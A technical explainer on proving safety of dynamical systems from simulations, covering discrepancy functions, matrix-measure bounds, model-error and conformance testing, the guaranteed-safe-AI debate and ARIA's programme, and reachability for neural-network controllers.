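A line of braking vehicles shows what this can do to a safety proof. The vehicles always stay at least 11.5 m apart, and the aim was to prove that they stay at least 1 m apart:

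| Vehicles | Gap proved by Verse (m) | Gap proved by JuliaReach (m) | Verse time (s) | JuliaReach time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.13 | 11.88 | 1.8 | 77.5 |
| 3 | 7.70 | 11.90 | 6.2 | 242.6 |
| 4 | 4.26 | 11.97 | 21.5 | 446.8 |

Both programs proved all three cases safe, and Verse was 21 to 42 times faster. But the gap Verse proved fell by about 3.4 m with each added vehicle. If that continued, the proved gap would be about 0.8 m for five vehicles, and the proof would fail even though the vehicles are far apart.

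Verse also can't represent a vehicle whose motion depends continuously on another's, such as a car whose cruise control constantly adjusts to the gap ahead. In Verse, one vehicle can affect another only by triggering a switch.

### Compared with a barrier certificate

The guarantee from a discrepancy function normally ends at the time limit T, whereas the guarantee from a barrier certificate has no time limit. The limit can sometimes be removed. For instance, if every trajectory from the starting set is back inside that set at some time t, then every state the system can ever reach from the starting set can be reached by time t. Mitra gives a procedure that uses simulations to over-approximate the reachable set over unlimited time.

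Barriers can also prove safety when there is no margin, as the car's barrier does for a starting gap of exactly 27 m.

If a search for a barrier fails, we don't know whether the system is unsafe or the search was too limited. Given enough time and precision, the simulation method will find a violation if one exists, and it returns a trajectory that engineers can examine.

It can also separate safe starting conditions from unsafe ones. Fan and colleagues did this for two cars travelling at 30 m/s, where the front car brakes and the rear car brakes after a delay. They divided initial gaps of 40 to 50 m and reaction times of 0.7 to 2.4 seconds into 170 small ranges. For each, DryVR either found that the cars would not collide or gave an upper bound on the collision speed. For gaps of 40 to 41 m and reaction times of 2.3 to 2.4 seconds, the bound was 17.5 m/s. These results rely on a learned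 discrepancy function, because the vehicle model was a black box.

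## Computing a discrepancy function from the equations

Duggirala and colleagues ask users to supply a discrepancy function β, an idea they took from software verification, where programmers annotate loops with facts that a checker can use. If the equations are available, a program can derive β from them instead. The simplest method needs only one number that describes f, while methods that give tighter bounds need the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives, over the region that the trajectories pass through.

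### The Lipschitz bound

Let y be the difference between the states x and x′ of two trajectories. Its rate of change is f(x) − f(x′), whose length is at most L|y| if L is a Lipschitz constant for f. So |y| grows by at most a factor of e^(Lt) in time t. According to Duggirala and colleagues, a program can compute L for linear, polynomial and some trigonometric functions. For other functions, some methods estimate L from samples, but an estimate that is too low makes the bound invalid.

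This bound assumes that any difference in velocity pushes the two states directly apart, so it can never shrink. It therefore grows even for the damped circuit, whose trajectories converge.

### Methods for converging trajectories

A contraction metric replaces the ordinary squared distance |y|² with yᵀMy, where M is a positive definite matrix. If M is constant, the condition is that

JᵀM + MJ + bM

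is negative semidefinite at every state, for some b > 0, where J is the Jacobian. Then yᵀMy shrinks at least as fast as e^(−bt). For the circuit, Duggirala and colleagues used the M with rows (2.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.75), and b = 0.5. Converting back to ordinary distance costs a constant factor, which gives a bound of about 2.1e^(−t/4) times the starting distance.

An incremental Lyapunov function V(x, x′) has to meet a weaker condition, because it may decrease at any rate. The one Duggirala and colleagues used for the circuit is their contraction metric divided by two, so it isn't surprising that both needed ten simulations.

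Neither method works for the braking car. Two cars braking from the same speed stay the same distance apart, so no such function can decrease. Duggirala and colleagues therefore also allow a V that grows, as long as its rate of change is at most γV for some constant γ. For polynomial equations, they use sum-of-squares tools to look for a quadratic V, trying negative values of γ before positive ones. The search may fail, except for some classes of linear system, where it is fully automatic.

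### The matrix measure

A better general bound comes from asking how fast y can get longer. When y is small, its rate of change is Jy, and so

d|y|²/dt = yᵀ(J + Jᵀ)y.

The matrix (J + Jᵀ)/2 is the symmetric part of J, and the rest of J only rotates y. The largest eigenvalue μ of the symmetric part, called the matrix measure of J, is therefore the fastest rate at which y can lengthen, so |y| grows by at most a factor of e^(μt). The matrix measure is never larger than L, and trajectories converge when it is negative.

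When y isn't small, J varies between the two states, and we need an upper bound on μ over a convex region that contains both trajectories. A linear system has the same J everywhere, so computing one eigenvalue is enough.

The braking car's Jacobian has rows (0, −1) and (0, 0). Its symmetric part has rows (0, −½) and (−½, 0), with eigenvalues ½ and −½, so μ = ½. Suppose we compare two cars that both start above 16 m/s, so that both are still braking after 2 seconds:

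| Method | What it needs to know | Largest growth in 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound, e^(Lt) | L = 1 | 7.39 |
| Matrix measure, e^(μt) | the Jacobian | 2.72 |
| Exact worst case | the solution of the equations | 2.41 |

These distances combine metres and metres per second as if they were the same unit. The worst case is when the car that starts closer is also faster. If it starts 0.38 m closer and is 0.92 m/s faster, it is 2.23 m closer after 2 seconds.

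In the earlier example with starting gaps of 28 to 30 m, using the matrix measure reduces the number of simulations needed for verification from 19 to five.

We can compute the exact factor because the car's equations are linear while it brakes. Fan and Mitra explain that for a nonlinear system, a similar calculation called sensitivity analysis leaves out an error that grows with the square of the starting distance.

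### Fan and Mitra's algorithm

For nonlinear systems, bounding the distance between trajectories requires a bound on the Jacobian over the region they pass through, but finding that region requires knowing how far apart they can get. Fan and Mitra solved this circularity in 2015 by using the Lipschitz bound for one short time step at a time.

Their algorithm starts from a simulation whose region at time tᵢ is Rᵢ, with a diameter of at most ε. It also needs L, a formula for the Jacobian, and the radius δ of the ball of starting states. It keeps a current radius Δ, initially equal to δ, and repeats the following for each time step of length τ:

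1. Compute d = (Δ + ε)e^(Lτ). This bounds how far any of the trajectories can be from the simulated one during the step.
2. Take the smallest convex set containing Rᵢ₋₁ and Rᵢ, and widen it by d. Call the result S. It contains every state that the trajectories can reach during the step.
3. Evaluate the Jacobian at the centre of S, and find the largest eigenvalue λ of its symmetric part.
4. Bound how much J + Jᵀ can differ from its central value anywhere in S. Call this bound e_S.
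5. Set the growth rate for this step to bᵢ = λ + e_S/2.
6. Replace Δ with (Δ + ε)e^(bᵢτ) and move to the next step.

With L = 3 and steps of 0.01 seconds, the Lipschitz bound widens the region by only 3%. This excess doesn't carry over directly into Δ, because step 6 updates Δ with bᵢ instead of L. But a crude L makes S larger, which can also make e_S larger.

The algorithm is sound because of a lemma that Fan and Mitra prove for each step. If two trajectories x and x′ are both within Δ of Rᵢ₋₁ when the step begins, the distance between them grows by a factor of at most e^(bᵢs) over the next s seconds of the step. The proof uses the convexity of S, which means that S contains the line segment between the two states at every moment. The difference f(x) − f(x′) is therefore y = x − x′ multiplied by an average of Jacobians from inside S. By a theorem on symmetric matrices, changing J + Jᵀ by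 at most e_S changes its eigenvalues by at most e_S. So no Jacobian in S has a symmetric part with an eigenvalue above λ + e_S/2, and |y|² grows at a rate of at most 2bᵢ|y|².

Multiplying the factors for all the steps gives

β = |x − x′| · e^(b₁τ₁ + b₂τ₂ + …).

This goes to zero as the starting states approach each other, so β satisfies both conditions for a discrepancy function, and the verification algorithm remains sound and relatively complete.

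An example from *Automatic Simulation-Driven Reachability Using Matrix Measures* (Fan, 2016) shows how much step 4 can overestimate the rate. The equations are p' = (p² + q²)/2 and q' = −p, and the region has p between −2 and −1 and q between 2 and 3. At the centre, λ is 0.31, and the error term adds 0.71, for a rate of 1.02. The largest eigenvalue anywhere in the region is 0.62, at p = −1 and q = 3.

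### Changing coordinates

Even the exact matrix measure can give a very loose bound. Fan and Mitra give the example of a linear system whose Jacobian has rows (0, 3) and (−1, 0). Its trajectories oscillate without spreading out. But the symmetric part of the Jacobian has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so μ = 1 and the bound on the distance between trajectories grows as e^t, reaching about 22,000 times the starting distance after 10 seconds.

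The problem is that the difference y moves around an ellipse. As it goes from the short axis to the long one it gets longer, and the bound treats this temporary growth as permanent. If we multiply the second variable by √3, the ellipse becomes a circle. The Jacobian in the new coordinates has rows (0, √3) and (−√3, 0), its symmetric part is zero, and the distance never changes. Converting back to the original coordinates costs a factor of √3, so

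β = √3 |x − x′|

at all times. This is the best possible constant, because a difference that starts on the short axis does become √3 times longer.

In general, if P is the matrix that changes the coordinates, the program uses the matrix measure of PJP⁻¹ and multiplies the resulting bound by P's condition number, which is the ratio of the most to the least that P stretches any vector. A nonlinear system may need a new P as it moves, and each change multiplies the bound by another factor. Twenty changes with a factor of √3 each would multiply the bound by 59,049, so Fan and Mitra keep the same coordinates for several time steps.

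Rescaling also helps when trajectories separate linearly instead of exponentially. The car has the same Jacobian when cruising at constant speed as when braking. Over 10 seconds of cruising, the distance between trajectories grows by a factor of at most 10.1, but the bound e^(μt) is 148. Multiplying the speed variable by 5 reduces μ to 0.1, and the bound becomes 5e, or 13.6.

### Results

Fan and Mitra tested the algorithm with and without coordinate changes, and compared it with Flow*. The table covers some of the tests with a time limit of 10 seconds of simulated motion:

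| System | Variables | Simulations, original coordinates | Simulations, changed coordinates | Time with changed coordinates (s) | Flow* time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 61 | 9 | 0.4 | 11.2 |
| Robot arm | 4 | 1,159 | 81 | 4.7 | 169 |
| Sinusoidal tracking | 6 | 753 | 185 | 13.2 | 258 |
| Fixed-wing drone | 7 | timed out | 321 | 20.8 | timed out |
| Helicopter | 28 | timed out | 585 | 67.7 | timed out |

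Each run had a time limit of 30 minutes. The helicopter result is less impressive than it would be for a nonlinear model with 28 variables. The helicopter model is linear, so its Jacobian is the same everywhere and step 4 has no error term.

Users had to supply a formula for the Jacobian, an upper bound on L and a function that bounds the error matrix, whereas Flow* needs only the differential equations. The program also couldn't handle systems that switch between modes. It used Matlab's differential equation solver and treated the solver's error tolerance as if it were a guaranteed bound. The theorem requires validated simulations, so strictly speaking the program's "safe" results were not proofs.

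The number of simulations depended heavily on the size of the starting set. For the drone, one simulation was enough when the starting set had a diameter of 20. A diameter of 40 required 257 simulations, and a diameter of 50 required 24,001, which took about 25 minutes.

### Searching for the best coordinates

Fan's 2016 thesis replaced the fixed recipe for choosing coordinates with an optimisation. For each time step, the program finds the smallest and largest value that each entry of the Jacobian can take in S. It then searches for the M that gives the lowest γ such that

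JᵀM + MJ − γM

is negative semidefinite for every matrix J within those ranges. The distance measured with M then grows by at most e^(γt/2). This resembles the condition for a contraction metric, except that γ may be positive.

There are infinitely many such matrices, but it is enough to check the corners, where every entry is at its minimum or maximum. For a fixed γ, the search for M is a semidefinite programme, so the algorithm tries a range of values for γ. However, k varying entries produce 2ᵏ corners, so a system with four variables could have 16 varying entries and 65,536 corners. Fan's faster alternative optimises M for the central matrix only, then adds an error term to cover the rest.

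On the earlier two-variable example, the faster method gives a growth rate of 0.31 instead of 1.02, and the corner method gives −0.3. The negative rate means that trajectories converge while they stay in that region, although the bound from the 2015 method allowed for divergence.

The program keeps the same M from one step to the next while it still works well enough. When it does change M, it fits the smallest new ellipsoid around the old one. Fan ran these tests with a validated solver. In the next table, each volume is that of the set computed for the final time, divided by the volume of the starting set:

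| System | Variables | Volume, 2015 method | Volume, 2016 method | Volume, Flow* | Time, 2016 method (s) | Time, Flow* (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 0.0023 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Robot arm | 4 | 29 | 0.31 | 3.0 | 9.3 | 355 |
| Engine control | 4 | 192 | 0.77 | 1,886 | 4.0 | 267 |
| Molecular network | 7 | 7 × 10⁴³ | 6.4 | 0.88 | 6.0 | 355 |
| Helicopter | 28 | 1 × 10⁶³ | 0.55 | 6 × 10³⁹ | 3.0 | 288 |

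Volumes exaggerate differences when there are many variables. For the helicopter, 10⁶³ corresponds to a set that became about 180 times wider in each direction on average. For the molecular network, the 2015 method's set became nearly two million times wider in each direction, too wide to be useful. Flow* computed a tighter set than the 2016 method for that system, but took 60 times as long.

The 2016 method is also far from exact on some simple systems. Fan tested it on a two-variable linear system in which both variables decay slowly and the second affects the first, much as speed changes the gap in the car example. The computed set had 29 times the area of the exact one after 10 seconds and about 1,600 times the area after 50 seconds, although both sets were shrinking.

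*Simulation-Driven Reachability Using Matrix Measures* (2017) presents bounds that use ordinary distance and bounds that use optimised coordinates, and reports that verification is sound and relatively complete with either kind.

### Systems with inputs and systems made of parts

So far the two trajectories have followed the same equations with no outside input. Huang and Mitra (2014), in *Proofs from simulations and modular annotations*, introduced input-to-state discrepancy for systems whose inputs may differ. It bounds the distance between the trajectories by

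β(|x − x′|, t) + ∫ γ(|u(s) − u′(s)|) ds,

where the integral runs from 0 to t. Here γ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. The first term covers the difference in starting states, and the second adds up the effects of different inputs.

Fan and Mitra's algorithm can compute such a bound too, using the Jacobian with respect to the input as well as the state. But the formula they printed in 2015 is wrong for some converging systems. Take x' = −x + u, and compare two trajectories that start together with inputs that always differ by 1. After 1 second they are 0.632 apart, but the formula gives a bound of 0.607. The mistake is that it applies the full second of decay to the whole effect of the input, including the part that has only just arrived. A correct version puts the decay inside the integral:

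e^(μt)|x − x′| + K ∫ e^(μ(t−s)) |u(s) − u′(s)| ds.

K is the largest factor by which the input can affect the rate of change. In this example, the corrected bound is exactly 0.632.

We can apply this bound to the car with uncertain brakes, where v' = −8 + w and w lies between 0 and 1. If we simulate with w = 0.5, the real disturbance differs from the simulated one by at most 0.5. Using the bound, we find that the disturbance adds at most 1.72 to the distance between trajectories after 2 seconds of braking. The true maximum is 1.41.

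Input-to-state discrepancy also lets a program analyse a large system in parts. Suppose a system has ten parts with four variables each, and each part's input is the state of some of the others. Finding a discrepancy function for all 40 variables together may be impractical. Huang and Mitra instead find one for each part, then build a small model with ten variables, one per part. Each variable bounds how far its part's state can differ between two trajectories, and therefore how far the input that part supplies to others can differ. Simulating the small model gives the bound for the whole system. If engineers connect the same parts differently, only the small model has to change.

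For instance, suppose there are two parts. In each, a difference shrinks at rate 2 on its own, but the other part's difference pushes it up at rate 1. With m₁ and m₂ as the bounds, the small model is

m₁' = −2m₁ + m₂ and m₂' = −2m₂ + m₁.

If both bounds start equal, they shrink as e^(−t). If the parts instead affect each other at rate 3, the bounds grow as e^t, but they are still valid and may be small enough to prove safety over a short time. *A composition theorem for bisimulation functions* (2013) combines functions for the separate parts in a similar way, but it needs trajectories to stay close, so it requires a small-gain condition, which limits how strongly the parts can amplify each other's differences.

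### Where these methods stop working

All methods based on the matrix measure need bounds on the Jacobian over whole regions. With only a black-box simulator, a program can estimate the Jacobian at sampled states by changing one variable slightly and rerunning the simulator, but these samples give no upper bound over a region, just as samples give no upper bound on a Lipschitz constant.

Look-up tables, which engine models often contain, cause a milder problem. If a table is interpolated linearly, the Jacobian is undefined at the entries where the slope changes. Fan's algorithms require a Jacobian that exists and is continuous everywhere, so they don't apply directly. The Lipschitz bound still applies, with L based on the steepest slopes. If the table jumps between values, there is no Lipschitz constant, so that bound doesn't apply either.

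Impacts are worse because there may be no discrepancy function. Suppose a perfectly bouncy ball is dropped from 5 metres and hits the floor after 1 second at about 10 m/s. A second ball that starts a millimetre higher lands a ten-thousandth of a second later. Between the two impacts, one ball is moving up and the other down, so their velocities differ by about 20 m/s. Starting the balls closer together shortens this interval but doesn't reduce the velocity difference. So no bound that holds at the moment of impact can shrink to zero as the starting states get closer. A hybrid model avoids this by treating the bounce as a switch between modes, with a separate β for the motion before and after it, although switches can widen the tube.

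Unstable motion is hard to bound even when f is smooth and fully known. As the tube widens, the Jacobian varies more across it, so the error term grows and widens the tube further. Fan notes that for systems that don't contract, this accumulated error may be unavoidable when a program computes the bound step by step.

Some of the growth also reflects real separation between trajectories. If nearby trajectories separate by a factor of e every second, even a perfect β requires balls ten times smaller for every additional 2.3 seconds. Fan and Mitra needed 570 simulations to verify the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, for 10 seconds. They needed that many even though the starting set was only 0.02 across and the unsafe set, x > 10,000, was hundreds of times further out than the system normally goes.

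## When the real system departs from the model

Every proof so far is about the equations, which the real system may not follow. When the braking car is travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 30 m, the barrier B = v²/16 + 2 − d equals −3, so the car is certified safe with 3 m to spare. But if the road is wet and the brakes can deliver only 5 m/s², the car needs 40 m to stop and hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. The proof is valid, but it assumes v' = −8, which is false on this road. A thinner reachtube or a proof checked in Lean would have wrongly certified the car as safe too, because both would rely on the same assumption.

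Designing for 5 m/s² instead gives the barrier B = v²/10 + 2 − d and raises the required gap from 27 m to 42 m.

### Building the error into the proof

Suppose the real system follows dx/dt = f(x) + e, where the error e can vary in any way as long as its length never exceeds w. We can treat e like the disturbances in the earlier barrier conditions. Along a real trajectory, B changes at the rate ∇B · f + ∇B · e. The second term is largest when e points in the direction of the gradient, where it equals |∇B|w. So B is a valid barrier for the real system if, at every state,

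∇B · f + |∇B|w ≤ 0.

A safety filter needs the matching change, which is to subtract |∇h|w from its estimate of h'.

The car's original barrier fails this test for every w above zero, because ∇B · f is exactly zero and the gradient never vanishes. No other barrier passes either, because an error in any direction includes an error in d' = −v, so a stopped car could creep forward at w metres per second until it hit the obstacle. Real cars don't do this, since the gap to a stationary obstacle closes at exactly the car's speed. The model should therefore include an error only in the braking, where the physics is uncertain. With v' = −8 + e and e no larger than 3, the barrier B = v²/10 + 2 − d changes at the rate v(e − 3)/5, which is never positive.

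For proofs based on simulation, we need to know how far the real trajectory can stray from the model's trajectory from the same starting state. If y is the difference between them, its length grows at a rate of at most L|y| + w, where L is the Lipschitz constant of f. The first term is the model stretching the existing difference, and the second is new error. Since y starts at zero, its length at time t is at most

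(w/L)(e^(Lt) − 1).

For the car, with L = 1 and braking that is off by at most 0.5 m/s², this bound is 3.2 after 2 seconds. The matrix measure gave a bound of 1.72 for the same case, and the true maximum is 1.41. Model error has much less effect in systems whose trajectories converge. If the matrix measure is −0.5 and w is 0.5, the real trajectory always stays within 1 unit of the model's.

Unlike a discrepancy function, this bound doesn't shrink when the starting states get closer together, so splitting the starting set into smaller balls can't remove it. After 2.5 seconds, when the model's car stops, the bound is 5.6. No number of simulations can prove that a start at 20 m/s with a gap below 32.6 m is safe, although a gap of 28.7 m is enough to be safe.

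### How large should the bound be?

A larger w is more likely to be true of the real system, but it also makes less provable. For the car at 20 m/s, the required gap depends on the weakest braking we allow for:

| Weakest braking (m/s²) | Required gap (m) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 27 |
| 7 | 30.6 |
| 5 | 42 |
| 3 | 68.7 |
| 1 | 202 |

The last row is roughly the braking that tyres can achieve on ice. A car that always kept 202 m from the vehicle ahead would be safe in almost any weather, but it would be useless in traffic. If the car might not be able to brake at all, no gap is large enough.

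Engineers can use different bounds for dry, wet and icy roads, but then the guarantee also depends on the car correctly detecting which kind of road it is on.

Physical limits supply some bounds without any data. These bounds are reliable but often not the ones a safety proof requires. For example, tyre grip sets an upper bound on how hard a car can brake, but the proof requires a lower bound.

### Fitting the bound to measurements

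Lützow and colleagues recorded eight 1.5-second braking runs with hot, cold, wet or corroded brakes. No single set of fitted constants matched all the conditions well. When they fitted one set to six of the runs, its mean squared error in pressure was roughly 8 to 16 times that of constants fitted to each run separately. They then added uncertainty sets just large enough to account for those six runs, and the model also enclosed the two runs they had held back.

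Two successes are weak evidence, and the formal guarantee is weaker still. If n runs determine p bounds, the model encloses a new run with an expected probability of at least

1 − p/(n + 1).

With six bounds and six runs, the guaranteed probability is only 14%. Reaching 95% would take 119 runs, and 99.9% would take 5,999. Lützow and colleagues say that useful guarantees would need many more runs, with more varied brake commands. The formula assumes that the new run comes from the same mix of conditions as the old ones.

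To test what happens when that assumption fails, they doubled a gain in the pressure controller. On the next run, the pressure rose faster than the old model allowed, and the measurements left the predicted set between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. They had to enlarge the bound on one term in the pressure equation by about a third and nearly triple the bound on the torque error to enclose this run. But one new run can't restore the statistical guarantee, which requires enough measurements from the modified brake.

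Engineers can also fit bounds to the parts of a system separately. Lützow and colleagues proved that if each part's model encloses the behaviour of the real part, the connected models enclose the behaviour of the whole system. However, the resulting reachable set is wider than if all the bounds were fitted together.

Gaussian-process regression, a statistical method for estimating an unknown function, lets w vary with the state. It uses measured differences between the real rate of change and f to estimate the error at every state, with a standard deviation for each estimate. The standard deviation is small near the measurements and large far from them. Under assumptions about the noise and about how irregular the error function can be, the true error stays within a known multiple of the standard deviation, with a chosen probability. The limit on irregularity plays the same role as a Lipschitz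 constant for a black box, and the measurements can't establish it. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) cites work that uses Gaussian processes to bound reachable sets. Its own method measures the shift between simulator and reality as a distance between probability distributions, an approach covered later.

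More data can reduce uncertainty about a system's fixed equations, but random disturbances will continue however well we know those equations. *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (Modares, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the two separately. In its simulated example, using data and prior knowledge to refine the descriptions of both made the final reachable set 55% smaller, mostly because the equations were better known.

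Their guarantee also weakens over time, unlike that of a barrier certificate for a model with a worst-case bound. If the model and each step's disturbance bound can each fail with probability δ, the guarantee for k steps holds with probability at least 1 − (k + 1)δ. With δ = 0.001, this lower bound is 99.5% after four steps, about 90% after 100, and zero after 999.

### Conformance testing

A conformance test uses measurements of the real system to check whether its model is reachset conformant. In *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021), a robot's model passes if every measurement lies in the reachable set computed for the same starting state and commands.

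A single measurement outside this set refutes the model, but no amount of testing can prove it correct, because there are always starting states, commands and conditions that nobody has tested. In their work on uncertainty sets, Lützow and colleagues say that finite data can't certify exact conformance.

One statistical guarantee for new runs was tested on recordings from a KUKA industrial robot arm. With bounds set from 200 half-second test cases, the models enclosed about 98% of new cases, compared with the guaranteed average of 97%. The measurements had been filtered to remove high-frequency motion, so the result doesn't cover fast vibrations. The guarantee also doesn't cover changed operating conditions, such as a much heavier load.

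In *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, Lützow and Althoff (2024) tested EDGAR, a full-size automated vehicle. They set the bounds from 84 test cases and checked them on 304 others, each with ten time steps. The model enclosed 98.9% of the new measurements. The measurements it missed could be spread across as many as 11% of the new test cases.

Enlarging all the uncertainty sets by 20% raised the figure to 99.2%. Enclosing every measurement required tripling the original sets. These allowed an error of 2.8 m in one position coordinate, so the tripled sets allow about 8.5 m. Proving that the car can brake in time would then require a correspondingly larger gap. Lützow and Althoff blame outliers in the data and suggest removing them. Removing them is reasonable if the sensor was wrong, but not if the vehicle really moved that way.

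Another approach is to start with a verified model and test whether existing software follows it. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) does this for the controller that keeps a car on its planned path in Autoware, an open-source driving system. In simulation, the controller's accuracy corresponded to tolerances of 0.2 to 0.4 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed. Conformance was lower in the more realistic of the two simulators. The tests didn't use a real car, and the researchers left collision avoidance to future work.

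The right conformance test also depends on the property we want to prove. A model that encloses the system's possible states at each moment is enough to show that the system never enters the unsafe set, but claims about the order of events require a model that can reproduce whole runs. In simulated pendulum tests by Lützow and colleagues, models that enclosed 99% of new runs moment by moment could not reproduce any of them from start to finish. Fitting the models to whole runs fixed this, and for a simulated quadrotor it made the reachable sets only about 1% larger.

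### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes using proofs like these for AI systems that act in the world. In this approach, a world model describes how the AI system and its surroundings may behave, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. For the braking car, the world model would be the equations with their error bounds, the specification would be a gap of at least 2 m, and the verifier could be a program that checks barriers.

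In the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that the world model is unattainable because physics, chemistry and biology have no complete sets of symbolic rules. Even if they did, Dickson argues, it would be very difficult to get models and initial data accurate enough to prove strong guarantees about AI in the real world. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes a similar case about biology. The speaker says some proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, plus quantum chemistry.

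Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can be incomplete as long as it covers the effects that matter for the specification, if possible by over-approximating them. For instance, a braking proof needs a lower bound on friction but not a theory of rubber. The F-16 tests described earlier support this, because the filter kept the jet out of restricted airspace even though it used a very simple model. They also show a drawback of simplification, since the load factor slightly exceeded its limits.

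This answer works well for narrow specifications but poorly for broad ones. Suppose we want to prove that a newly designed microbe will never harm anyone. We know so little about its possible effects that any over-approximation of them would include harmful ones, so the proof would fail. A model that allows for brakes that might not work at all has the same problem.

Steve Omohundro, a proponent of provably safe AI, gives a different answer in a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Omohundro agrees with most of Dickson's points, but expects AI systems to become much better at mathematics and thinks that more powerful adversaries will make proofs more necessary. The first prediction has held up well, since language models now write barrier certificates and Lean proofs. But mathematical skill mainly helps with finding proofs. Someone still has to measure how slippery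 a road is, although AI could help design the measurements and fit the models.

AI systems could also learn the world models themselves. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for learned models that a program can analyse formally and whose errors are measurable, so that agents can detect and correct deviations. A good average prediction score would not be enough. An error estimate based on samples has the same limits as the vehicle and robot tests above. Yu (2026) points out in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that unsafe decisions can also come from errors in observation, memory, planning or execution.

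Another safeguard is to check the world model while the system is running. This can reveal a false assumption, but it helps only if the system still has a safe option. If our car starts braking 30 m from the obstacle on the wet road, its first deceleration measurements will refute the model, but by then no command can prevent the collision.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this approach through a £59m programme, described on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme began in 2024 and has since moved away from the physical systems at the centre of the dispute.

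The programme originally planned to demonstrate AI with mathematical safety guarantees in safety-critical settings, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis from May 2026, Ammann writes that the plan changed because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

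ARIA moved £18m from training specialised AI models to building general tools for modelling and proof. It also dropped a planned second call for projects on physical systems, although existing projects will run to completion. One of these models pharmaceutical supply chains, based on interviews with more than 80 people in the industry. The programme now focuses on cybersecurity, and ARIA is spending £22m on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure.

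David Dalrymple, who directed the programme before Ammann, gave another reason in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). If AI is going to change society sooner, the programme needs results sooner, and feedback comes much faster in information technology.

None of these reasons is that world models proved impossible, but the change means that the programme will provide less evidence on the question Dickson raised. Program code describes what software does far more completely than any equation describes a road or a cell. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but denies that it can replace other work on AI safety.

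Ammann cites an earlier US programme, HACMS, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. This is good evidence that verified software can resist attack inside a physical machine, but the proofs didn't cover how the helicopter flies.

The revised thesis still lists energy grids, medical devices and robots among possible later uses. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether there will be another call for applications before then.

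## Neural-network controllers in a loop with known dynamics

A trained controller doesn't have to add uncertainty to the model. Suppose we know a vehicle's equations and the weights of its controller, a neural network that takes the state x as input. The network is then a long formula k(x), and the closed loop dx/dt = f(x, k(x)) is a known model. To prove safety, however, a program has to bound the formula's output over whole regions of states, and the bounds that are easy to compute are often too loose to be useful.

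### Why the earlier bounds work badly

The simplest networks are chains of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a constant vector and applies an activation function to each entry. Common activation functions include ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. Neither function increases the distance between two inputs, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most the norm of W, which is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) derives bounds of this kind for several types of layer.

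These bounds multiply across layers, so three layers of norm 3 give a Lipschitz constant of up to 27. If dx/dt = k(x), the bound on the distance between two trajectories then grows by a factor of e²⁷, or about 5 × 10¹¹, in one second. Under this bound, two trajectories that start a micrometre apart could be 500 km apart one second later.

The real growth is usually much smaller than the bound, partly because layers can cancel each other's effects. If the first layer sends 3x to two ReLU neurons, and the second subtracts one neuron's output from the other's and multiplies the result by 3, the output is always zero, even though the product of the two layers' norms is 18. The bound also grows even when trajectories converge, as with the damped circuit. For example, the controller k(x) = −27x has the same constant of 27 but pulls states together very quickly.

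The matrix measure would detect this convergence, but it needs the Jacobian. ReLU has a kink at zero, so a ReLU network generally has no Jacobian at states where some neuron's input is zero. Fan and Mitra's algorithm needs a continuous Jacobian, so it doesn't apply directly. Tanh networks have a continuous Jacobian, but a program still has to bound it over a region.

Ruan and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant to search for a network's largest and smallest outputs. In practice, they estimate this constant by multiplying the steepest slope found so far by a safety factor, instead of using the layer product. This makes the search faster, but the result can be wrong if the network is steeper than the estimate somewhere between the samples.

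The exact set of outputs of a ReLU network can be computed because the network is piecewise linear. But Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022) note in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* that this set can have up to 2ᵛ pieces for a network with v neurons, or about a trillion for 40 neurons.

### Following a set around the loop

Most programs instead compute a reachtube by following a set of states around the control loop. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, describe the general method for a controller that reads the state at fixed intervals and holds each command until the next reading:

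1. Start with a set X that contains every starting state.
2. Push X through the network, layer by layer, to get a set U that contains every command the network could give.
3. Compute a set that contains all the motion during one control period, from any state in X.
4. Take the part of this set that belongs to the end of the period as the new X, and repeat until the time limit.

The method is sound, but every step may add states that the system can't reach. Much of this excess can come from step 3 if the program treats the command as independent of the state.

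For example, suppose a car is x metres past its parking position, and its network commands a speed of u = −x m/s. (Two ReLU neurons are enough for this, because ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) = −x.) The car holds each command for 0.1 seconds, so x becomes x + 0.1u = 0.9x. If the car starts within 1 m of its parking position, it will be within 12.2 cm after 20 control periods.

Now suppose the program records only that x and u are each between −1 and 1. It then has to allow for x = 1 and u = 1 together, that is, for a car that is already too far forward and drives further forward. The computed range grows to between −1.1 and 1.1 after one period and extends 6.7 m in each direction after 20, even though the controller works perfectly.

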